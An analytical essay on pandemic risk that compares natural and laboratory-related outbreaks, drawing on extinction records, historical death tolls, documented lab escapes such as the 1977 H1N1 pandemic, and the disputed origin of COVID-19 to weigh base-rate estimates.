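Toby Ord, who helped write the 2019 paper, makes a similar concession in *The Precipice*. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the passage at length in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023). Ord weighs denser populations and faster travel against better medicine and public health, and finds it hard to know which has changed the risk more. He calls this uncertainty bad news, since "we were previously sitting on a powerful argument that the risk was tiny". But if the old risk was below 1 in 2,000 a century, it would have to grow at least 20-fold to reach 1%, which he considers unlikely.

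The frogs are a reason for some caution about that last step. Over 50 years, they were lost to chytrid fungi at a rate of about 230 per million species-years, roughly 130 times the highest fossil rate for mammals from all causes. Comparing amphibians with mammals is crude, and many of the lost frogs lived on a few mountains. Still, by moving a fungus, people raised the danger from disease for a whole class of animals by far more than 20-fold. Humans don't live in the small, separate ranges that made those frogs so easy to eliminate, but the example shows that the danger from disease can rise greatly in a short time.

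Baum also objects to treating extinction as the only outcome that matters. Civilisation has existed for about 10,000 years, and its modern, global form for far less, so most of the 200,000 years provide no evidence about whether it would survive a pandemic. A disease that kept enough people from work could interrupt food supplies. One that caused lasting neurological damage could leave too few people able to run complex systems. Neither would have left much evidence among hunter-gatherers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues bounded only the risk of extinction, so this objection limits what can be concluded from their result but doesn't show that it is wrong.

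Ord accepts that most of the remaining danger from natural pandemics lies in a permanent collapse of civilisation. Thorstad replies that Ord gives no argument for expecting such a collapse, so even Ord's low estimate of a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100 lacks support. Thorstad doubts that 10,000 reruns of COVID-19 would include even one such catastrophe. A reader answered that the reruns should be of natural pandemics in general, some of which might kill more than half or even 90% of those infected.

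The reader's comparison is better, because COVID-19 is only one of many possible pandemics and a fairly mild one. But nobody knows how often the most severe pandemics occur, so Thorstad is right that the estimate rests on judgement. His claim that the fossil record reveals only one confirmed mammal extinction from disease, on Christmas Island, is weaker. The evidence for that case comes from museum skins and eyewitness reports rather than fossils. Fossils seldom preserve signs of an epidemic, so a shortage of fossil cases is weak evidence of how many there were.

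### Extrapolating from past death tolls

Epidemics recorded in the centuries when ships and then aircraft connected the continents offer another way to estimate the far end of the range. Statistician Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses both human death tolls and species extinctions to estimate how often catastrophes happen. It counts 11 events since 1500, including wars and famines as well as epidemics, that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade. That is about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Disasters ten times as deadly were roughly a tenth as likely, so one that killed 10% would come about once in 500 years.

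Steinhardt uses a fossil extinction rate of about one per species per million years. Extinctions come in pulses, during which the rate is roughly two to ten times higher.

The two reference classes give very different rates if one extends the first to events that kill everyone, which Steinhardt does not do. If the frequency halves each time the death toll doubles, such an event would have a 0.02% chance of happening each year, or 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the fossil rate. Had humans faced that risk constantly, their chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been e^(−40), or less than 1 in 200 quadrillion. Either the risk has risen enormously or, more probably, the pattern stops holding well before the death toll reaches 100%. The last tenth of humanity would be harder to kill than the first, because the survivors would be the people who were hardest to reach or infect.

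Vasco Grilo made a fuller extrapolation for epidemics in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*. He estimated the share of the world's population that epidemics killed in each year from 1500 to 2023, then fitted a Pareto distribution, a curve often used for rare extremes, to the worst years. The curve gives the chance that the share exceeds 100%. He repeated the fit with different cutoffs for which years counted as the worst.

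| Lowest yearly death toll included | Yearly chance of extinction from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0.2% of world population | 0.02% |
| 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 7.3% | 0.0001% |
| 7.4% | 0.001% |
| 10.1% | About 1 in 10³⁴ |

The estimates span about 30 orders of magnitude. The last one uses only the two worst years, 1519 and 1520, which Grilo says are too few to support a conclusion. Moving the cutoff from 7.3% to 7.4% raises the estimate about elevenfold, which suggests that a few years determine the curve.

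The death tolls for those years, which determine the extreme end of the curve, also look wrong. Grilo assumed that historical sources missed most epidemic deaths, and corrected for this with a formula he had used for deaths in wars. The formula implies that sources recorded only about 6% of epidemic deaths in 1520, so he multiplied that year's figure by nearly 16. His corrected totals for 1519 and 1520 add up to 20% of the world's population. If Koch's 55 million deaths were about 10% of humanity, 20% would be more than 100 million deaths in two years, mostly in the Americas, where Koch estimated that only 60.5 million people lived. A few of the deaths were from outbreaks elsewhere, such as in China and Ireland, but they can't plausibly account for the difference.

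Readers raised other problems. One had analysed the same data and found that a curve that falls more steeply at the high end fitted well and gave much lower chances of extreme death tolls. He also pointed out that yearly figures split up the worst pandemics, which lasted several years. Another objected to including the Americas in the 1500s, because humanity today is not isolated from a larger population carrying diseases adapted to humans, as people in the Americas were. Grilo replied that his own guess for the chance of extinction from a natural pandemic was below 1 in 10 billion a year. That is far lower than every fitted value except the one based on two years, so even he gave the curves little weight.

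Death tolls are more useful for predicting pandemics of a size that has already occurred. Simulations in the Center for Global Development's *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023) put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, or about one every 33 to 50 years. Baum cites a similar figure of 1.6% a year for pandemics that kill at least 0.1% of the world's people. Neither estimate depends on guessing what would happen to the survivors.

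## Laboratory-related outbreaks on record

Estimates of natural pandemic risk can draw on several centuries of recorded epidemics, but the laboratory record is shorter and has larger gaps. It includes thousands of infections among workers, several dozen incidents that reached the public, and one pandemic, in 1977, that most specialists now attribute to laboratory or vaccine work. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

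"Lab leak" can refer to any of four events, which differ enormously in how often they happen:

- A worker catches a pathogen and infects nobody else.
- The first person infected passes it on to a few others.
- An outbreak infects many people in one area.
- The pathogen spreads around the world.

In 2009 a researcher in Chicago died of plague caught at work. According to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, doctors gave preventive antibiotics to 30 other members of the laboratory, one household contact and 61 other close contacts. Nobody else is known to have fallen ill.

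A local outbreak can begin without a sick worker. For example, a factory that vents bacteria into the air can infect a whole neighbourhood even if nobody passes the disease on. Spills and lost samples that infect no one don't fit any of the four categories, although many published lists include them.

### Smallpox in Birmingham and SARS in Asia

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught smallpox in August 1978 and died the following month. She was the last person known to die of the disease. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, note that she worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory and seems never to have entered it. How the virus reached her is still uncertain. There is much less doubt that it came from the laboratory, because the last natural case anywhere had occurred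 in Somalia ten months earlier. Parker's mother caught a mild case and survived.

The virus that causes SARS, a severe respiratory disease, escaped from laboratories six times within a year of the 2003 epidemic. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes each case. In Singapore, a graduate student who thought he was handling West Nile virus fell ill in August 2003, and investigators found that SARS virus had contaminated his samples. In Taiwan that December, a scientist hurrying to leave for a conference cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then flew to Singapore while infected. Neither man infected anyone else.

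The other four escapes happened at one institute in Beijing in early 2004. Three of the four infected workers did not infect anyone else. The fourth, a graduate student who did not work with SARS, travelled home by train while ill. Her mother caught the disease while caring for her and died. A nurse who treated the student also fell ill and infected five more people. In total, 11 people caught SARS in the Beijing escapes, four of them at work. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people.

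Only one of the six escapes spread beyond the first patient. The sample is small, and SARS was relatively easy to contain because patients seldom infected others before they had symptoms. The same investigators would have had much less time to contain a virus that spreads before people feel ill.

### Leaks from factories and vaccine plants

The largest well-documented laboratory-related outbreaks began in places that produced microbes in bulk. In July and August 2019, a plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou was making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that causes fever and joint pain in people. The plant used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas carried live bacteria downwind. By the end of November 2020, the city had tested 68,571 people and counted 10,528 cases, about 15% of those tested. It reported no deaths.

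Dhawan and colleagues write that transmission continued for at least a year after the plant lost its licence. But brucellosis rarely passes between people, and blood tests can detect an infection months later, so the rising count may mostly reflect wider testing. Dhawan and colleagues also call this the largest laboratory-origin outbreak on record, although three others in their review infected more people: the polio, influenza and encephalitis outbreaks in the table below.

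| Outbreak | How it began | Reported toll | Evidence of a laboratory or plant origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio, western United States, 1955 | Cutter Laboratories sold vaccine that contained live virus | Tens of thousands of mostly mild infections; 164 people severely paralysed, 10 dead | Very strong: live virus in the vaccine, cases among those who received it |
| Influenza, worldwide, 1977 | Laboratory accident or vaccine trial | Millions infected; estimates of deaths vary widely | Strong, but the exact source is unknown |
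| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Unknown route from a laboratory | Two infected, one dead | Very strong |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | A Soviet weapons plant ran without an exhaust filter | 96 infected, 66 dead by Soviet figures; possibly over 100 dead | Very strong: autopsies, location of victims, later official admission |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis, Venezuela and Colombia, 1995 | Possibly virus from a diagnostic laboratory | At least 100,000 infected, about 300 dead | Disputed |
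| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Separate infections at one institute | 11 infected, one dead | Very strong |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, 2019 | Vaccine plant released contaminated gas | 10,528 infected, no deaths reported | Very strong: the vaccine strain, downwind of the plant |

Sverdlovsk fits awkwardly in this list because the plant was producing a weapon, not doing research or making a vaccine, but most collections include it. Dhawan and colleagues' remaining case, the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright, England, affected only livestock.

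The 1995 encephalitis outbreak, caused by a virus that mosquitoes carry between horses and people, is the least certain case. The virus was genetically identical to one that local laboratories used in diagnostic tests, and it had barely changed from a strain collected in 1963. Viruses normally accumulate mutations as they spread, so one that closely matches a decades-old strain was probably kept frozen during those decades.

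However, a nearly identical virus caused more outbreaks in Venezuela between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with it. The lineage had evolved about ten times more slowly than expected since 1995. If it could stay almost unchanged in nature for five years, it might have done so for longer, and some of the researchers who had proposed a laboratory origin reconsidered. Nobody has found a natural mechanism to explain such slow change.

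### The influenza pandemic of 1977

The same kind of evidence is stronger for the influenza pandemic of 1977. The virus was H1N1, a subtype that had disappeared from people in 1957. Chinese laboratories isolated it again in May and June 1977, in Liaoning province and the city of Tianjin. It reached the Soviet Union later that year and then spread around the world. The illness was usually mild, and most of the sick were under about 21 because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957.

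*The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that the genes of the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) describes the virus as missing decades of evolution. Influenza changes quickly in people, pigs and birds, so hidden circulation in an animal cannot easily explain why the virus had changed so little.

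Natural freezing could explain the reemergence of H1N1 in 1977. In 2006, researchers reported finding H1N1 in meltwater from Siberian lakes that migrating birds visit, which suggested that ice might preserve the virus. Two years later, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey showed that the meltwater virus was a laboratory contaminant. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, conclude that the epidemic was probably not natural.

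The two main remaining explanations are that a laboratory worker accidentally caught a stored strain, or that a vaccine trial gave people a live virus that was supposed to be too weak to spread. Manheim and Lewis also consider deliberate release possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

Several pieces of evidence support a vaccine trial as the source of the 1977 virus. In early 1976, an outbreak of a different H1N1 virus at Fort Dix, an American army base, made governments fear a pandemic and gave them a reason to work on H1N1 vaccines. The small number of mutations in the 1977 virus suggests that it left storage about a year before anyone detected it, which would be shortly after the Fort Dix outbreak. Many samples of the virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened vaccine viruses do. In 2004 the virologist Peter Palese reported that a Chinese colleague, C. M. Chu, had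 told him that the virus came from a trial on several thousand military recruits.

None of this is conclusive. Chu's account is second-hand, and no trial records have emerged. Some of the 1977 samples grew normally at higher temperatures, and virologists have found temperature-sensitive influenza viruses that arose naturally. A laboratory preparing for a trial could have had an accident before the trial began, so the trial and accident explanations overlap. Either would make this a laboratory-related outbreak, and the only one generally accepted to have become a pandemic.

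### Searching virus genes for signs of laboratory growth

In March 2026, Havens, Kosakovsky Pond and colleagues published new genetic evidence on the 1977 outbreak in *Dynamics of natural selection preceding human viral epidemics and pandemics*. They tested whether viruses had evolved in an unusual way just before they caused outbreaks.

Some mutations change a virus's proteins, while silent mutations do not. Most protein changes harm the virus, so natural selection removes them, and the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations stays low. The ratio shifts when a virus moves to a new environment, because different changes become harmful or useful. A laboratory is one such environment, since a virus growing there no longer has to spread from animal to animal.

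The team compared this ratio across three parts of each virus's family tree: normal circulation in its usual host, the branch leading to the human outbreak, and early spread among people. They checked the method on viruses that researchers had grown in cell cultures or laboratory animals. UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation* reports that these viruses showed clear and reproducible signs of having been grown this way.

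Selection on the viruses behind Ebola, Marburg, mpox, the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19 looked the same just before the outbreak as it had in the animal host. The original SARS virus had changed while circulating in palm civets, which probably passed it to people. The 1977 influenza virus showed a shift similar to that in laboratory-grown viruses.

This result adds a second line of evidence for laboratory growth, separate from the missing decades. It doesn't show whether the 1977 outbreak came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, because vaccine work and other laboratory work both involve growing viruses. HyPhy's *Viral selection preceding zoonoses*, a summary from the makers of the software used in the analysis, nevertheless describes the result as resolving the debate over 1977. Gigi Gronvall, the co-author of the 2015 paper, told *The New York Times* (Zimmer, 2026) that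 it was more evidence of a failed attempt to make a weakened vaccine.

The method has limits. James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist who called the 1977 result "very cool", warned that scientists sample only a fraction of a virus's evolution. A public review of the 2025 preprint included a request that the team test whether changing the length of the three periods would alter the findings. The preprint listed SARS among the viruses with no change before the outbreak, but the published paper reports a change, so results for a single virus can depend on the data or details of the analysis.

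The test also looks for prolonged growth in a laboratory. If a researcher caught an unaltered virus from a bat sample, the virus's genes would reflect only its history in bats. Sergei Kosakovsky Pond, one of the study's leaders, made a similar point about COVID-19. Temple University's *Temple research may help scientists better prepare for future pandemics* (2026) reports that his team found no human manipulation, but that this finding covers only the kinds scientists have seen before.

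### The dispute over COVID-19

According to Zimmer, COVID-19 has killed more than 25 million people, so any count of laboratory-related deaths depends heavily on the virus's origin. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold live wild mammals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses.

An advisory group of 27 scientists, which the World Health Organization (WHO) appointed in 2021, produced the main official review of the origins of SARS-CoV-2. The group judged spread from animals to be the best-supported hypothesis (WHO, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, 2025). It found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately manipulated the virus in a laboratory (The Conversation, *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability*, 2025), but it could not rule out an accidental laboratory-related event (CIDRAP,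 *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*).

The group also said it had not received much of the information it needed, and WHO (2025) kept all hypotheses open. IPS (2025) reported wide criticism that the assessment added little, and blamed much of this on data that China never supplied. In early 2026, 23 of the original members again concluded, in Nature's *COVID’s origins*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

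Worobey and colleagues reported in 2022 that the earliest known COVID-19 patients lived unusually close to the Huanan seafood market, including patients with no known link to it. Many of the market swabs that tested positive for the virus came from the area where traders sold live wild animals. Some also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus. SARS had begun in a similar trade in 2002.

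Critics answer that doctors first looked for cases around the market, which could have made the cluster seem tighter than it was. Several early patients had not been to the market. Investigators took the swabs after the outbreak had started, so infected shoppers or traders could have left the virus behind. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or identified the species that carried the virus to people. Defenders of the market hypothesis reply that the live animals were gone before anyone could test them.

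The closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live in bats in southern China and Laos, more than 1,000 kilometres from Wuhan, but the Wuhan Institute of Virology had collected many bat coronaviruses. In 2018 the institute's American partners applied to a US agency for money to alter such viruses, but the agency turned them down. The virus has a feature on its surface protein that its closest known relatives lack, and it spread well among people from the start. China has refused to share laboratory records, so outsiders cannot check what the institute held.

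The case for a laboratory origin also has gaps. There is no public evidence that the institute had the virus, or one similar enough to have become it, and no worker there is confirmed to have been infected before the outbreak. Dhawan and colleagues write that no direct evidence supports a laboratory accident, and that the unusual genetic features can arise naturally. Havens and colleagues' results suggest that a virus can be good at infecting people without first adapting to them, which weakens one of the main arguments for a laboratory origin. The results do not rule out that an unaltered virus accidentally infected a worker.

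Dhawan and colleagues also compared COVID-19 with seven laboratory-related outbreaks, from which they had drawn a list of 33 indicators. These include an unusual strain, odd geography and slow official communication. They found several matches but declined to give a verdict. The comparison would be more informative if they had scored natural outbreaks in the same way, since governments have concealed those too. For example, China was slow to report the original SARS epidemic, which is generally considered natural.

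Some researchers on each side have a stake in the answer. UC San Diego discloses that four of the genetic study's authors have been paid for consulting or expert testimony on COVID-19. Raina MacIntyre helped write both the 2026 review and an earlier paper whose scoring tool favoured a laboratory accident.

**The intelligence agencies.** US agencies disagree, mostly with low confidence, which in their usage means that the information is thin, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability. These were their positions by January 2025, based on a declassified summary from 2023 and later public statements:

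| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural exposure | Low |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| Central Intelligence Agency | Laboratory | Low |
| One further agency | Undecided | – |

All the agencies agreed that the virus was not developed as a weapon. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had estimated in 2020 that a laboratory origin was 80–95% likely. Counting how many agencies favor each origin is a poor way to settle the question, because they share much of the same information and the public can't examine it.

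The US administration attributes Covid-19 to a laboratory leak, which the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents as the true origin. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that the scientific evidence alone made him certain of a laboratory origin. That June, the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported a dispute between Tulsi Gabbard, appointed in 2025 to lead US intelligence, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist during the pandemic. The release of Fauci's diaries in July revived the argument, according to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

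Scientists as a group lean towards an animal origin for COVID-19 but are not certain. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research-related accident 21%. About one in five thought an unnatural origin at least as likely as a natural one. Virologists know the evidence best, but critics discount their opinions because a finding that research had caused the pandemic would damage their field.

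### How many events there have been

Published totals for laboratory incidents differ mainly because they count different things.

| Collection | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Lewis | 1975–2016 | Accidents, lapses and deliberate uses involving high-risk pathogens | 71 |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 1901–2024 | Accidental leaks from laboratories | 70, of which 56 caused cases in the community and 29 caused deaths |
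| A review of published reports | 2000–2021 | Infections and escapes worldwide | 309, eight of them fatal |
| US government reports | 2004–2010 | Possible releases of regulated pathogens | 639, with 11 infections |
| Canadian government reports | 2016–2022 | Incidents in regulated laboratories | 928, with 361 confirmed exposures |

The third row comes from *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, which attributes 69% of the events to workers' procedural errors. The American figures come from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, and the Canadian figures from *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024).

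Six of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events were deliberate attacks or alleged tests on people, and many of the rest, such as lost samples or breaches of the rules, infected nobody. Only three clearly led to person-to-person spread: the 1977 pandemic, the Birmingham smallpox case and the Beijing SARS escapes. The list also contains errors, such as classing smallpox as bacterial, so it is better for finding cases than for calculating rates.

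In the most serious near miss on record, a company mistakenly sent the virus that caused the 1957 influenza pandemic to more than 6,000 laboratories around the world. The virus was in kits sent in 2004 and 2005 to test whether the laboratories could identify influenza strains. No one was infected, but the virus had not circulated among people since the 1960s, so few younger people would have had any immunity.

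### Why most accidents go unreported

Laboratory accidents may go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear embarrassment. Weapons programmes hide their accidents because the programmes are illegal. Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

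The number of recorded events depends heavily on who has looked for them. Manheim and Lewis found 52 events from 2003 to 2016, but only 19 from the 28 years before. Some of the increase probably came from the expansion of research on dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001. But campaigners also used freedom-of-information requests to obtain American records from 2003 onwards. About 70% of the events took place in the United States, where such requests are possible.

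An anonymous survey in Belgium gives the best idea of how many laboratory infections go unreported. Only three infections there had become public, but in the survey, workers reported another 74 to 95 from 2007 to 2012. These included 19 to 26 with more dangerous pathogens, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. By those figures, about 3% or 4% of the infections had become public. The survey included hospital as well as research laboratories, so the share for research laboratories alone could differ.

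Compulsory reporting helps, but only with the infections the rules cover. The American reports for 2004 to 2010 include no deaths, although the Chicago researcher died of plague in 2009. He was working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted. In Canada, where the rules cover many ordinary pathogens, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* found only three confirmed infections in a year, at least two of them with common food-poisoning bacteria.

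Multiplying every kind of event by the Belgian ratio would greatly exaggerate the number of unrecorded outbreaks, because larger events are harder to hide. A mild infection in one worker may leave no trace except antibodies, but everyone notices a pandemic, though its cause can stay hidden, as it did for decades after 1977.

### Estimates of the accident rate

To compare laboratory and natural pandemic risk, analysts need to know how often a laboratory has an accident. Their estimates range from once every few decades to less than once in the age of the universe.

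Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester published two of the best-known figures in 2014, 0.2% and 2.4% per laboratory each year. The lower one rests on American government data, which recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at high-containment facilities. The higher one matches an official risk assessment for a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. Reviewers calculated from it that foot-and-mouth virus had about a 70% chance of escaping and causing an infection over 50 years. The yearly chance that gives this result is:

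1 − 0.3^(1/50) = 2.4%

The US government then changed the design and commissioned a new assessment, which put the chance at 0.11% over the same 50 years. That is about 1 in 46,000 a year, roughly 1,100 times lower than the earlier annual estimate. Better engineering explains part of the drop, but a National Research Council panel objected that the new assessment used unrealistically low rates of human error.

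Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose bird flu experiments had caused much of the controversy, gave a far lower figure in 2015. He estimated that work in his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

| Estimate | Event counted | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, higher | Escape from one laboratory | 42 years |
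| Klotz and Sylvester, lower | Infection of a worker | 500 years |
| US reports for 2004–2010, divided among all high-containment laboratories | Infection of a worker | About 870 years |
| Revised assessment for the Kansas laboratory | Escape of foot-and-mouth virus | 46,000 years |
| Fouchier | Infection that spreads, from his laboratory | Over 33 billion years |

The third row uses the 11 reported infections and the 1,362 high-containment laboratories that the United States had in 2008. Many of those laboratories did not handle regulated pathogens, so the calculation probably understates the accident rate. Klotz and Sylvester's lower figure covers the same country and nearly the same years, but differs because it uses fewer infections and far fewer laboratories. A "laboratory" can be one room or a whole institution.

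Fouchier was estimating a different event, since most infected workers infect nobody. He also argued that his facility was much safer than average, with vaccinated staff, extra barriers and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution in turn, which works only if the precautions fail independently. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and independently, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if one vial in 10,000 is mislabeled and nobody applies the safeguards to it, the risk is at least 100 times higher.

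This kind of failure happened in Singapore, where a student had no reason to take precautions against SARS because he did not know the virus was in his samples. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who had published their own higher estimates, objected that Fouchier's result was implausible given the record of real accidents.

The SARS escapes suggest a rate higher than 0.2%. At that rate, six escapes would take about 3,000 laboratory-years, and far fewer than 3,000 laboratories are likely to have been working with the virus in 2003 and 2004. Even if the four Beijing infections count as one escape, the resulting total of three would take 1,500 laboratory-years. However, choosing SARS because it escaped so often gives a rate that is too high for pathogens in general.

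In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of the most controversial experiments and commissioned a risk study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon's 2016 report modelled how an infection might begin, leave the building and spread. Gryphon found too little data on laboratory workers' mistakes to predict reliably how often accidents would happen, so it mainly compared the risks of different kinds of research.

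## What base rates can and cannot say about natural against laboratory risk

Even a reliable accident rate would not show whether laboratories or nature are more dangerous. Most infected laboratory workers infect nobody, and most animal viruses that get into a person spread no further. To compare the two sources, one has to choose a level of severity, such as a million deaths or human extinction, and then work out for each source:

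yearly risk = outbreaks started per year × chance that an outbreak reaches that severity

The source that starts more pandemics may not pose the greater risk of extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nature starts four pandemics a century and laboratories start one, and that the chance of wiping out humanity is 1 in 100,000 for each natural pandemic and 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory one. Nature would then cause 80% of pandemics, but laboratories would account for 96% of the extinction risk. Someone who says nature is the greater risk and someone who says laboratories are can therefore both be right, if the first means the number of pandemics and the second means the chance of extinction.

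A fatal laboratory accident can still be very unlikely to cause a pandemic. In early October 2026, news broke that a technician had died at an institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, that works on plague. *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) collected several forecasts. Sentinel, a group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated a 0.7% chance that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the next 12 months. An AI forecasting service gave 1%, mostly because of the regular outbreaks in Madagascar, and put the chance of a pandemic from the laboratory at "effectively zero". Russia had not confirmed that the disease was plague, and none of about 190 contacts was known to have fallen ill.

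Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the yearly risk that research on pathogens with pandemic potential would end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. They started with a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1%, from Gryphon Scientific's risk study, that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic. They doubled it to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research is American, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would have that outcome, so their estimate came to between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million a year.

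They call the figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". If the chance were 1 in 100, the estimated risk would be 100 times higher. Better accident records would improve only the estimate of how often outbreaks start.

Counts of extinct species give a rough idea of how often natural disease drives species unlike ours extinct. They can't be used to estimate how often natural outbreaks kill a million people, and they provide almost no information about laboratory-related outbreaks of any severity.

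### Fifty years without a laboratory-caused extinction

No research accident is known to have driven a species extinct, but this is very weak evidence that laboratories are safe, even from accidents that severe.

If the chance of a laboratory-caused human extinction is p each year, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. Fifty years without such an extinction therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above about 6% a year, and hardly anyone would have proposed a risk that high.

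The quiet years can't distinguish between the risks that people do argue about:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 50 years without the event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 60.5% |
| 6 in 100 | 4.5% |

Dividing 99.995% by 99.5% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.005, which measures how strongly the evidence favours a risk of 1 in a million over 1 in 10,000. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the lower risk a probability of 50.1%. The period without an event would have to last about 30,000 years before they should favour the lower risk by 20 to 1.

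The same arithmetic explains why the survival record puts a much tighter limit on natural risk. Humans have lived with natural disease for 200,000 years, 4,000 times as long as the 50 years used here for laboratories, so the upper limit at the same confidence is 4,000 times lower. This doesn't mean that natural risk itself is 4,000 times lower, because two equal risks would have limits that far apart if one had existed for 200,000 years and the other for 50.

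Other species add little evidence about how natural and laboratory risk compare. The closest thing to a test is the release of two laboratory-held viruses among European rabbits, in France and Australia. The species survived both. Two releases without an extinction are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of extinction as high as 78% per release. Biologists' findings about how the rabbits survived are much more informative than this count.

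### Counting pandemics instead

Six respiratory pandemics have spread around the world since 1918. Five were influenza, in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009, and the sixth was COVID-19. Most specialists trace the 1977 pandemic to laboratory or vaccine work. That makes the laboratory-related share one in six (17%) if COVID-19 had a natural origin, and two in six (33%) if it did not. In the 2024 survey, specialists put the chance that COVID-19 came from a research-related accident at 21% on average, which makes the expected share 20%.

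Six cases are very few. If each pandemic were an independent draw from a fixed mix of sources, one laboratory case in six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.4% to 64%, and two with a share from 4% to 78%. Changing what to count moves the figure about as much as changing one's mind about COVID-19:

| Pandemics counted | Number | Laboratory share if COVID-19 was natural | Laboratory share if it was not |
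|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory, since 1889 | 7 | 14% | 29% |
| Respiratory, since 1918 | 6 | 17% | 33% |
| Respiratory, since 1933 | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| Respiratory, since 1970 | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| Respiratory, since 1980 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Since 1918, adding HIV and Zika | 8 | 13% | 25% |
| Respiratory, since 1918, at least a million deaths | 4 | 0% | 25% |

Of these start dates, 1933 is the best justified, because scientists first isolated a human influenza virus that year. No laboratory could have released the 1918 strain, so including 1918 makes laboratories look safer than they were. Starting in 1970 makes them look more dangerous than they were, because the period opens just before the one accepted laboratory pandemic. Starting in 1980 excludes that pandemic.

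Counting deaths gives an even wider range. Suppose 1918 killed 50 million people, COVID-19 killed 25 million and the other four pandemics together killed about three million, including perhaps 700,000 in 1977. Laboratory-related pandemics would then account for about 1% of the deaths if COVID-19 was natural and about a third if it came from a laboratory.

Much more research is done now than during most of the period since 1918, so the laboratory share of past pandemics may understate the present share. An online forecast for the decade from 2024 used recorded laboratory accidents, new maximum-containment laboratories and virology papers as rough measures of risky research, and fitted a single growth rate of 2.5% a year to all three. If research had grown at that rate since 1918, today's volume would be about 2.9 times the average for the period. The one laboratory pandemic would then count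 as 2.9, against five natural ones, which raises the laboratory share from 17% to 36%. If COVID-19 is also counted as a laboratory pandemic, the share rises from 33% to 59%.

This adjustment assumes that the risk from a given amount of research has stayed constant. If safety had improved by 2.5% a year, the improvement would have offset the growth in research. Natural outbreaks may be increasing too. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that human epidemics of some high-priority animal viruses are growing exponentially.

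The online forecast estimated how many accidental pandemics each unit of research had caused, then used its growth rate to project that forward. Counting only the 1977 pandemic as accidental, it predicted 1.2 accidental pandemics in the decade and a 56% chance of at least one. Counting COVID-19 as well, it predicted 2.1 and a 76% chance. Its author thought these figures were too high and expected natural pandemics to be more common, at a long-run average of about 2.5 a decade.

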